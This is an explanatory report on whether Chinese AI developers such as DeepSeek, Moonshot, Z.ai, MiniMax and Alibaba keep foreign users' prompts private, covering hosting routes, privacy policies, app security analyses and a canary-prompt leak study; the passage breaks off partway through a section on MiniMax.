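# Chinese AI models and the security of foreign users' data

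## Which Chinese models are used abroad, and in what ways?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response, such as an answer, a summary or code. Chinese companies make several of the most capable ones. People and businesses elsewhere use them, sometimes through the Chinese companies' own apps and sometimes through American or European firms that run copies of the same models. The security debate is largely about the text users send to these models. A prompt is everything that reaches the model in one request, including attached files, code and the earlier conversation. The company whose computers run the model receives all of it in readable form, since a model in ordinary use cannot work on encrypted text. Foreign governments fear that the Chinese state could then obtain the text from the company by legal order, informal request or covert means, known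 in the debate as government access. Whether that concern applies to a particular user depends first on which company receives the prompt, which can't be determined from the model's name alone.

### The developers and their models

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is probably the best known abroad, mainly because of the R1 model it released in January 2025. In 2026 it released the full version of V4-Pro on 13 August, the smaller V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October. These dates come from a release list, running to November 2026, on the page where DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.2, a model that came after R1. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, including K3, released in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro, released in October. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. Its new Qwen4-Max entered the agent ranking of Arena, a site where users vote blind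 on models' output, in the week of 16 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes M4, and Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, makes GLM-5.4.

None of these matches the best American models. On 8 December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The Chinese models' price advantage has also shrunk. In the same tests, GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic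 charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5.

Chinese developers offer open weights, which the leading American developers mostly do not. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once they are published, anyone can download and run the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the open-weight families, as distinct from models like Claude and GPT, which customers reach only through an API, the interface through which their software sends text to a hosted model and receives its answer. The strongest models a company can download are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, at a level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which had been published only two days before the ranking,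 was 177 days behind.

### Four routes for one contract

Suppose that an employee of a British engineering firm wants a summary of a forty-page supply contract and has settled on a Kimi model.

The employee can paste the contract into Moonshot's own app or send it through Moonshot's API, which Willison used to try K3.1 Pro on its first day. Both are hosted services, meaning apps, websites or APIs that run the model on computers the operator controls, so Moonshot receives the contract. A Chinese developer may keep foreign users' data in China, or it may run its international service through a subsidiary somewhere like Singapore, with the parent company still in China. For every recipient, it therefore matters both where its computers are and which state can give it orders.

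The firm might instead have an account with a router such as OpenRouter, an American service that passes each request to one of many inference providers. These companies run models, often ones made by others, and sell access to them. Both OpenRouter and the provider that handles the request then receive the contract. That provider could be an American company such as Fireworks AI, or it could be Moonshot, since developers also sell their own APIs through routers. In that case, Moonshot receives the contract, as it would have through the app. Customers can restrict requests to named providers, but those who do not may not know beforehand which country the text will go to. Some providers promise zero data retention, which means they will not store prompts or answers after serving the request, but on this route the promise gives little protection unless the router and the provider both make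 it.

Large cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, also run open-weight Chinese models for their customers. The customer contracts with the cloud provider and chooses the region where the model runs, such as Ireland or Virginia. The model's developer receives none of the customer's data and may not know that the customer uses its model. If the cloud provider is American, the company holding the customer's text is subject to American courts, wherever the data centre is.

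If the firm downloads the weights and runs the model on its own hardware, no outside company receives the contract, though the model's origin may still affect how it behaves. The obstacle is the models' size. DeepSeek's small model, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 552 gigabytes of memory, which takes a server with several high-end graphics processors. K3.1 Pro is far bigger, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the class of three trillion parameters. Smaller models run on smaller machines but perform less well. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored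 twenty-three below. When Mozilla surveyed some 1,400 developers about the difficulties of open models, the cost of infrastructure came first at 27 percent, just ahead of security, privacy and compliance at 26 percent. A small firm with a confidential contract is therefore likely to run the model on another company's computers.

Foreign users can run a Chinese model outside the developer's own service only if the developer publishes the weights, which it may do late or never. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Others could then deploy the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). During the twelve days between, foreign customers who wanted Moonshot's best model in practice had to send their prompts to Moonshot, directly or through a router. DeepSeek has since published a risk-management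 framework under which it may restrict the weights of its most capable future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If it does, foreign users of those models will have fewer ways to keep their text from DeepSeek.

### Why coding assistants and agents send more

Unlike the employee with the contract, a programmer using a coding assistant often does not know what went into the prompt. A coding assistant is a kind of agent, a program that lets a model work in steps by reading files, running commands or opening web pages.

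Suppose a programmer types one line asking why customers cannot log in. Software on the programmer's machine sends the model that question, a list of the project's files, and the contents of those that look relevant. The model often responds with a request for another file or the output of a command. The software sends this along with everything that went before, because the model typically keeps no memory from one request to the next. After twenty rounds, with no further typing by the programmer, whoever runs the model may have received a large part of the company's source code.

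A project folder can also contain material more sensitive than source code. Configuration files often contain passwords and access keys for databases and cloud accounts. A leaked key can expose more than a leaked contract, because whoever finds it may be able to open every record it protects. Error logs can hold customers' names and email addresses. Comments and documentation contain many links to internal wikis, ticket systems and shared documents, some of which open for anyone who has the address.

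The newest Chinese services can take in large amounts of such material. K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens in a single request, enough for several long books or a mid-sized codebase, and Moonshot AI offers a chat app, a coding product called Kimi Code, and a browser extension. In November 2026, DeepSeek added file input, web search and URL reading to its API. Chinese models are also winning foreign customers for coding and agent work, which sends the most text. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but they judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

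### How much foreign use there is

OpenRouter's traffic is the usual measure of use because the company publishes it. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models that handled the most tokens there in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week beginning 3 August, compared with 9.17 trillion for American models.

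Chinese models do lead on OpenRouter, but it is only one router. It serves customers who shop around among models, while many large users of Claude or GPT buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider, so their use doesn't appear in its rankings. The Chinese models' volume on OpenRouter is also modest. Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks alone was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, across all the models it hosts. This daily total exceeds what the Chinese models drew on OpenRouter in that whole week. The rankings also don't show who ran the models, so a token counted for DeepSeek may have gone to DeepSeek or to a provider in the United States.

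The most detailed account of use by particular companies comes from the US Congress. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a fifty-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. It concluded an inquiry that began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and extended to the delivery company DoorDash in July. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and want them out of federal contract work. Their account of the companies, though, rests mostly on what the three firms told the committees in documents and briefings, and they present the firms as examples without claiming that they are typical.

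Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The models run on a service provider's computers in the United States. This is the cloud route or very close to it, so guests' messages go to Airbnb and the American provider, not to Alibaba.

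DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families, counting only those it had approved, deployed and spent at least $5,000 on in computing and operating costs. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. One model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could switch most of its other uses to different models almost at once. DoorDash and Airbnb both told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash therefore probably runs downloaded weights, on its own machines or a host's, rather than using the developers' paid APIs. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the committees themselves accept that a company running the models on American soil is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China.

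Anysphere's customers, by contrast, could not tell that a Chinese model was involved. The company built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The connection became public only when an independent developer identified the base model. A Cursor user's code goes first to Anysphere, an American company. A firm that builds on open weights can train and run the result without sending anything back to the original developer, so the use of Moonshot's model is not evidence that Moonshot sees the code. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny names the operator of the computers that run Composer 2.

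This kind of use is hard to measure. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository for open models, according to the committees, but one download can serve millions of people or none, and it creates no billing record. The House Homeland Security Committee said in April that the inquiry would cover models that customers reach through an API as well as open weights (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). At the three companies, the inquiry mainly documented the use of open weights, which can keep text from reaching the Chinese developers. Neither the download share nor OpenRouter's rankings include people abroad who type directly into the DeepSeek or Kimi apps, which send every prompt to the developer.

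## What do hosted Chinese services collect, and where does it go?

When an employee pastes a supply contract into a hosted chatbot, the operator's privacy policy is usually the only account of what happens to the text next. The policy states what data the company collects and why, how long it keeps them, and with whom it may share them. Lawyers tend to write such policies broadly, so a policy is better evidence of what a company has reserved the right to do than of what it does. Customers can't inspect the company's servers, and outsiders can only examine the software and watch what leaves their own phone or browser, as two security firms did with DeepSeek in early 2025.

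### What DeepSeek declares

DeepSeek's (2026) privacy policy, dated 10 February, covers its apps, websites and related software. The data controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., whose registered address is in China. A user in Leeds or Toronto therefore deals directly with the Chinese company rather than through a foreign subsidiary.

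DeepSeek collects users' account details, everything they enter into the chatbot, and any messages they send to customer support. It asks users not to enter sensitive information, such as details about health, religion, sexuality or immigration status. This makes users responsible for withholding such information, though many ask chatbots about these topics.

DeepSeek also automatically records the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and its rough location, unique device identifiers and, on the website, cookies. It processes logs and location data too. An early version of the policy mentioned "keystroke patterns or rhythms", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. The phrase, which alarmed many readers, probably refers to the timing of a user's typing, which can help a website tell people from bots or recognise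 a returning visitor. It is not evidence of a keylogger, which records what someone types in other programs. American chatbots collect a similar volume of data, as Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* pointed out.

DeepSeek may use nearly all of this to train its models. The part of the policy written for Europe lists user input, account data, logs, location and device data among the material for training and improving its technology. As legal grounds, it gives users' consent, where DeepSeek asks for that, and the company's "legitimate interests", a basis in European law that doesn't depend on consent. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, found that under the December 2025 version, European users had a right to keep their data out of training, and users could switch off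 a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". He doubted that regulators could check whether DeepSeek honours such requests. Even with the setting off, every prompt still goes to DeepSeek's servers.

The policy sets no fixed period after which DeepSeek deletes a conversation. DeepSeek keeps user input for as long as the account exists, and may keep data longer to meet legal obligations, to deal with a breach of its rules, or for a business interest such as improving its services. Users can delete their chat history or the whole account, but even then DeepSeek commits to deleting or anonymising data only when it decides it no longer needs them.

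DeepSeek shares user data with service providers, who must follow its instructions, and with companies in its own group, which provide storage, security, analytics and "foundation model training", among other things. It doesn't name the group companies. (DeepSeek's owner is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund.) Users can also expose a conversation by creating a public link to it, and DeepSeek warns that web crawlers may then collect the text.

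DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to "access, preserve, and share" any of the data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. The European section gives court and police orders as examples. There, DeepSeek also claims a legitimate interest in sharing data with "regulators or other government entities", which covers more than responding to binding orders. Such clauses are standard in the industry, so they reveal little about how often DeepSeek hands data over. Their effect depends on which authorities can make demands of the company, and these include Chinese authorities because DeepSeek is in China.

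DeepSeek's servers are there too. It states that it will "directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China."

### How the wording on storage changed

Sources disagree about when DeepSeek added that sentence. According to Christakis, the version in force when DeepSeek reached Europe, dated 5 December 2024, did not mention where the company stored data, and DeepSeek first acknowledged the Chinese servers in an update of 14 February 2025.

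Accounts written before the update contradict him. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), the law firm's January review of the policy for corporate clients, cites it as stating that all personal data was stored on servers in China. Michigan Public reported the same at the end of that month, citing DeepSeek's terms of service. On 11 February, three days before the update, Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate warned residents that DeepSeek might store their data in China (*The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app* (2025)). More than one text may have been in circulation. An early DeepSeek policy listed two ways of collecting data, from users and automatically, while the version of 14 February 2025 listed three, including collection from other sources. It seems likely that DeepSeek disclosed the storage in China from the start, or nearly so, and that the February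 update added a section addressed to Europeans.

That section told European users, in careful wording, that DeepSeek's servers were in China and that their data might reach those servers through "a direct provision" by the user or "a transfer" by DeepSeek or a third party. Christakis found the same wording in the version of 22 December 2025, next to the blunter sentence about direct collection, which applied to users worldwide. By 10 February 2026, the European section repeated the blunter sentence instead.

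The difference between providing and transferring data has legal consequences under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Chapter V restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the EU has not recognised as adequate, including China. Christakis argues that no transfer occurs when a user in Lyon types into DeepSeek's app, because a transfer requires an exporter and the text goes straight from the user to the Chinese controller. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, contain a similar example and conclude that Chapter V does not apply. Some regulators have nonetheless treated DeepSeek's practice as a transfer. Even if Christakis is right, DeepSeek still has to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including a valid legal basis, transparency and adequate security. The change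 in wording from "transfer" to "directly collect" is consistent with his reading, under which DeepSeek has fewer duties.

### Other services: China, Singapore and some gaps

Moonshot keeps Kimi users' data in China as well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 4 August, commits Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. to storing personal information in China and not providing it to anyone abroad without the user's separate consent. This protects users in China against foreign access, but for users elsewhere it is a promise to keep their data in a foreign country. The policy seems written for the Chinese market, since it invokes China's Personal Information Protection Law, provides for login through WeChat, and gives the Chinese text priority over the English. However, Moonshot's English-language help page, *Data Usage and Sharing*, also places the servers in mainland China.

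Moonshot says it collects conversations, uploaded files, the user's phone number, device identifiers, a list of the device's sensors, and clipboard contents when the user pastes something in. With the user's permission, it also collects precise location and voiceprints. It counts text selected with Kimi's browser plugin as input, so a user can send Moonshot part of a web page or an internal document without typing anything.

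Under Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 29 September, the controller of foreign users' personal data is a Singapore company, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. It "generally" processes the data in Singapore, where its group companies and their suppliers are "typically" located, but the policy guarantees neither location. Z.ai may pass data to affiliates for processing and reserves the right to process them in other countries.

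MiniMax has a similar arrangement. The AI Agent Index's *MiniMax Agent* entry lists the developer as Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology Co., Ltd., but under MiniMax's (2025) subscription terms, customers contract with Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. in Singapore. MiniMax (2026) also names Nanonoble as the provider of its M3 model in the training data summary it published under the EU's AI Act. MiniMax's *Privacy Policy* is an overview that directs users to separate policies for the API, the agent, audio and video, and warns that practices may differ between them. The audio policy, which MiniMax (2025) updated on 9 December, says that Nanonoble generally doesn't move data out of Singapore. That statement appears in a passage for Singapore residents, so it may not cover a prompt sent from Germany to MiniMax's language models.

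Alibaba sells access to Qwen through Qwen Cloud. In the terms, Alibaba Cloud lists contracting parties that include companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the US state of Delaware. Qwen Cloud states that it handles API prompts in memory and does not keep them in permanent storage after returning the answer.

| Service | Contracting company or controller | Country of storage | Training on users' text | Retention | Disclosure to authorities |
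|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, chat | Hangzhou company | China | Yes, with an opt-out | While the account exists, sometimes longer | If it believes in good faith that this is necessary |
| Kimi, chat (Moonshot AI) | Beijing company as controller | China | Yes, after removing identifying details; opt-out on request | As long as the service's purposes require | May process data without consent on authorities' instructions |
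| Z.ai, chat | Singapore company | Generally Singapore | May use data to develop and improve the service | While the account exists, sometimes longer | If it believes the law requires it, or to protect legal rights or vital interests |
| Z.ai, API | Singapore company | Generally Singapore | Processes data only on the customer's behalf | Does not store prompts or answers | Will tell the customer of a binding request unless the law forbids it |
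| Qwen Cloud, API | Alibaba companies in several countries | No permanent storage by default; country of processing unclear | No | Until it returns the answer, by default | Unclear |
| MiniMax, audio | Singapore company | Generally Singapore | Not mentioned | As long as necessary or as the law permits | May respond to any government or regulatory request |

DeepSeek and Moonshot say they store chat users' data in China, while Z.ai and MiniMax say they normally do not. The Singapore companies' policies allow them to send data elsewhere but don't show how often they do. The companies' terms on disclosing data differ less than their addresses suggest. MiniMax's clause on government requests doesn't specify a government, so it could cover a request from Beijing as well as one from Singapore.

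### Chat accounts and APIs

A company's promises about the same text can differ depending on whether it arrives through a chat service or an API. Moonshot trains on chat users' conversations after removing identifying details. To opt out, a user must write to customer support and prove their identity, and the request can take up to 30 days to register. The opt-out covers the whole account. Moonshot then stops using old and new conversations in its training data, but models it has already trained don't change. API customers don't need to opt out because, according to Moonshot AI's *Data processing & security*, the company doesn't train on their prompts or the model's answers. The company also says it does not persistently store this data "for training purposes", which leaves open whether it stores the data for other reasons, such as investigating abuse. Files uploaded through the API stay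 on the server until the customer deletes them.

Alibaba also treats chat users and API customers differently. Qwen Chat's privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, says the company may use "de-identified user content" to improve its AI models. Qwen Cloud promises API customers that it will never train on their prompts. It also promises not to store them, but with exceptions. If a customer uses caching, which avoids processing the same long text repeatedly, the text remains in memory until the cache expires. One of its interfaces, the Responses API, stores the conversation so that the customer's software doesn't have to resend it each time. Qwen Cloud also logs the time and size of every request for billing. Business customers have a separate contract, Qwen Cloud's *Data Processing Addendum*, which adopts the GDPR's definitions and also covers British law.

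Z.ai makes the firmest commitment. In the addendum for API customers, it promises not to save any prompts or answers on its servers. If it keeps that promise, it will have no past prompts to hand over to an authority that orders their disclosure. The promise does not protect customers against an order to start recording, because Z.ai's computers must still read each prompt to answer it.

DeepSeek's commitments are less clear. Its privacy policy doesn't cover people who use another company's app built on DeepSeek's API, and leaves that company to explain what happens to their data. The blogger cncsmonster reviewed the API terms in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?* and found nothing that permits or rules out training on customers' prompts, and no setting to opt out. This is one person's reading. A firm that needs a promise not to train on its prompts can ask DeepSeek for one in writing.

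Removing identifying details protects people better than it protects companies. If Moonshot deleted every name from the forty-page supply contract, the prices and delivery dates would remain. Privacy policies may not cover such material, because they deal with personal data. Moonshot says that information which cannot identify a person is not personal information in the legal sense, and that would include much source code or an engineering drawing. A company with trade secrets therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with the provider.

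The contract for the ordinary Kimi app offers users little protection. Users who accepted Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 21 January, agreed to use Kimi only for personal, research, educational or entertainment purposes, and not to upload third parties' confidential information for business without the right to do so. An employee who pasted in a supplier's contract could well have broken those terms. Moonshot limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the preceding twelve months.

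### What NowSecure found in DeepSeek's iPhone app

NowSecure, a Chicago company that tests mobile apps for businesses, published an analysis of DeepSeek's iOS app on 6 February 2025 (NowSecure, 2025), less than two weeks after the app reached the top of Apple's download chart. NowSecure's researchers ran the app on real iPhones, intercepted its traffic and disassembled its code with a tool called radare2. They also used a tool called Frida to observe individual functions while the app was running, which let them see data before the app encrypted it and after the app decrypted it.

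They found that DeepSeek's app sent some data over the internet without encryption. When a user first opened it, the app registered the phone with an outside service. The service's name is Chinese for "risk-control cloud", which suggests fraud prevention. The unencrypted requests contained the phone's language setting, device and operating system details, and an identifier for the organisation. A second request contained a much fuller profile of the device, parts of which the app had compressed and encrypted. Anyone on the network path, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi or a hacker inside a telephone company, could have read or altered the unprotected parts. Apple's iOS normally blocks unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek had turned that protection off for the entire app.

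NowSecure listed the exposure of prompts among the dangers for businesses, but the traffic it documented doesn't show that prompts were sent unencrypted. In the list of internet addresses published with its analysis, the app's chat functions all use encrypted connections, and the unencrypted requests register and profile the device. On this evidence, an eavesdropper could have learned that a phone was running DeepSeek, and something about that phone, but could not have read the conversation.

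The second flaw was weak encryption inside the app. One function in DeepSeek's app used Triple DES, an old cipher that security specialists no longer consider safe, with the key written into the program. Triple DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, so anyone who downloads the app can extract the key needed for decryption. The function also lacked an initialization vector, a changing value that makes the same text look different each time a program encrypts it. The researchers found that the data passing through the function was a user ID generated by the app, so the weakness they demonstrated did not affect chats. They also recovered a username and password from a cache on the phone, but an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone in hand to do the same.

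The app sent performance and usage data to Volcengine, the cloud platform of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. This finding attracted the most attention. NowSecure listed the kinds of device data involved and also found that the app processed the device's name, which on an iPhone often includes the owner's name. Such details can identify a person when combined with an IP address and data bought from advertising brokers. They can also make an otherwise unremarkable prompt significant. In a hypothetical example from NowSecure, two people ask which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. One appears to be a student, while the other is using a new iPad on an American network reserved for emergency services.

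Companies commonly rent this sort of monitoring from a cloud provider, and a provider that only stores a client's data differs from a partner that may use it. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was just using ByteDance's cloud service or sharing information with ByteDance more broadly. NowSecure had not yet finished analysing the Android app, but its founder, Andrew Hoog, expected it to be much the same.

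It is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the encryption flaws. Christakis reports that DeepSeek blocked transfers to the ByteDance company behind Volcengine in at least one country, South Korea, after the privacy regulator there intervened. NowSecure's results are reliable for the early February 2025 version of the app, but apps change with every update, so the results are weak evidence about the version in the App Store today.

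### The China Mobile code in the web login

A day before NowSecure's report, the Associated Press reported that the script browsers download when users log in to DeepSeek's website contained links to systems that China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, uses to verify people's identity. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found the links after deciphering the code, which had been heavily scrambled to make it hard to read. The code also appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device. In 2019, the US communications regulator refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States, citing national security. *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025) described the code as potentially able to send users' login information to China Mobile.

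The Associated Press asked two academic security experts, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, to check the claim. Tau (2025) reported in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* that both confirmed the links. Feroot and the academics saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule out that the code became active for other users. Reardon thought it probably did, for some people or some ways of logging in. The analysis covered login data and did not include the mobile apps, so it provides no evidence that China Mobile received anyone's conversations.

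The code may have a fairly ordinary purpose, which is to let people log in with their phone number. Many Chinese services offer this, and the telephone company can confirm that the number belongs to the device. Kimi's policy describes a "one-click login" that takes the number from the phone in place of a password. A site built for Chinese customers would need a connection to China Mobile for this, and the code would do nothing for a visitor with a Canadian number, which would fit what the testers observed. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it hard to believe that the code was accidental. Under this explanation, it would be deliberate but innocent. Obfuscation and device fingerprinting don't settle the question, since many websites use both against fraud. Neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile answered the Associated Press, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek has since removed the code.

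### Coding tools

These two studies examined a chatbot as it was in early 2025. Much sensitive text now goes through coding assistants, and researchers have published far fewer measurements of what the Chinese ones transmit.

These tools can send prompts, including source code, to whoever runs the model, and telemetry, which is reports on how people use the tool and where it fails, to the tool's maker. Alibaba's coding tool, Qwen Code, works with models from several providers. Under Qwen Code's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice*, Alibaba Cloud's privacy terms apply to programmers who use Alibaba's subscription. If they connect the tool to a different provider, that provider's terms apply. A programmer in Dublin could therefore use Qwen Code with a model that another provider hosts in Ireland and send Alibaba no prompts.

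Changing the provider does not necessarily stop the telemetry, which could be a harmless count of crashes or could include file names and fragments of code. Error reports are a particular concern because they can contain what the user was working on. Z.ai's chat policy, for instance, allows it to collect "any communications or content present at the time of the error".

A firm can test what a tool sends by installing it on an isolated computer with an invented project. It can plant distinctive phrases in the project's files, route all traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, and search the recorded traffic for those phrases. This would show what left the machine and to which address, but not what the recipient did with the data afterwards.

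### Server, owner and contract can point to three countries

Looking up an IP address identifies only the first server that receives an app's data. That server's operator can forward the data to another country, or let staff there read it remotely, without leaving any trace on the user's phone. NowSecure reported that the app sent performance data to a domain belonging to ByteDance, a Chinese company. The server appeared to be in the United States, and its IP address belonged to Level 3 Communications, an American network operator. Looking up that address alone would have suggested that the data stayed in the United States and never reached a Chinese company.

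Kimi's terms and privacy policy diverge in the same way. Under the January 2026 terms, the user's contract was with Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company. In the August privacy policy, the data controller is the Beijing company, and the data are in China. The AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* entry also lists the Beijing company as the developer. A customer who read only the terms might have thought the service was Singaporean.

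A server's location matters mainly because it affects what the local authorities can do. Police with a warrant can seize a server in Singapore or order the data centre to copy its contents, no matter who owns the server. Location also affects which networks the traffic crosses.

Most of the debate is about the fear that the Chinese government will obtain foreigners' text, and a service's ownership affects that risk. A parent company in Beijing can usually give instructions to its subsidiary in Singapore, and the Chinese state can put pressure on the parent and its employees. Storing data in Singapore therefore means that Singapore's authorities may also be able to demand it, without necessarily preventing China's from doing so. How much Singapore storage helps depends on whether engineers in China can log in to the servers, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the subsidiary could refuse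 an instruction from its parent. The policies hardly cover these points. Storage in Singapore offers little protection against a demand made in China if staff there have full access, but they would have much less to hand over if the subsidiary controlled access and kept no prompts.

If something goes wrong, a customer would normally sue the contracting company, which made the promises. A European or Singaporean firm will probably find it easier to bring a claim against a company in Singapore than against one in Hangzhou. However, a liability cap like Moonshot's would make most claims pointless, and a subsidiary may have few assets of its own. The choice of contracting company doesn't determine which privacy law applies, since the GDPR covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever those companies are registered.

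None of the three countries helps a customer much in judging the risk of theft by outsiders. In January 2025, security researchers found that a DeepSeek database containing chat histories was open to anyone on the internet. It would have been just as open on a server in Virginia. The data that the iPhone app sent unencrypted were exposed along their whole route, starting with the user's own Wi-Fi network.

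## Do the companies keep users' prompts private and secure?

DeepSeek made an elementary security mistake by leaving a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz, an American cloud-security company, found it in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became famous, when its researchers checked which of DeepSeek's computers were reachable from the internet. They mapped about thirty web addresses, most of them unremarkable, and then tried less common entry points. Two addresses led to the database, which ran ClickHouse, an open-source program that companies use to store and search large volumes of logs.

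Anyone who found DeepSeek's database could query it from a browser and read the results. One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chat messages in plain text, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. According to Wiz, an intruder could also have taken full control of the database. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which closed the database in less than an hour. Wiz published its finding on 29 January. Its chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. There is no public evidence that anyone else copied the chats, but DeepSeek has not published access records that might show whether anyone did.

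Outsiders can rarely see so directly what a company stores. Dragos, an American industrial-security company, tried to learn what happens to prompts at services without an obvious security flaw by planting bait in its own prompts and waiting to see whether anyone took it.

### How Dragos baited its prompts

Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). The prompts contained secrets that existed nowhere else, including web links, computer names, passwords and keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, according to Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026).

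A canary link is useful because it is unique. Suppose Dragos puts a different web address in each of a thousand prompts, and each address contains a random string too long to guess. Three days later, a computer requests the address from prompt 612. Dragos's server records the request, and Dragos can look up when it sent that prompt and which model, router and privacy setting it used. Whoever or whatever made the request must have obtained the address, directly or indirectly, from that prompt.

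The AWS keys worked similarly. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that they were real but opened empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them.

Dragos treated any use of a planted secret as a sign that someone or something had read the prompt, but a link visit is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a login attempt. Some visits are harmless, since a chatbot with web search may open a link to answer the question, and a security scanner may open it to look for malware. A visit within seconds of the prompt could therefore be part of the service, though a visit three days later means that somebody kept at least the link. An attempt to log in to a stranger's cloud account with a key found in a prompt is much harder to explain innocently.

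Dragos also traced which companies each prompt passed through, since a router may send it to a provider that passes it on to another. Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time of the fetch. Dragos sent slightly faulty requests as well. When a server at the end of a chain rejects a request, each company along the way wraps the error message in one of its own, so the message that comes back reveals the layers. Dragos traced about two thousand routes with these methods, and several hundred included a system that it could not identify. A customer whose prompts took one of those routes would have had little chance of finding out who was handling the text.

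Some of the worst leaks had no known connection to a Chinese developer. Intruders were stealing prompts at three hosting providers, which Dragos did not name, and sellers on a marketplace for cheap model access were reading their customers' requests. But Dragos's main example of a company disregarding customers' privacy settings was a Chinese AI developer.

### What happened to links sent to MiniMax

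Moore's post did not name the developer, but OpenRouter did in an email that it began sending to paying customers on 21 November. Several recipients posted the email on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the email named MiniMax. Reuters also identified MiniMax on 26 November. Apple had removed Talkie, MiniMax's companion-chat app, from its App Store on 25 November because of sexual content, and Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) reports no technical link between the two cases.

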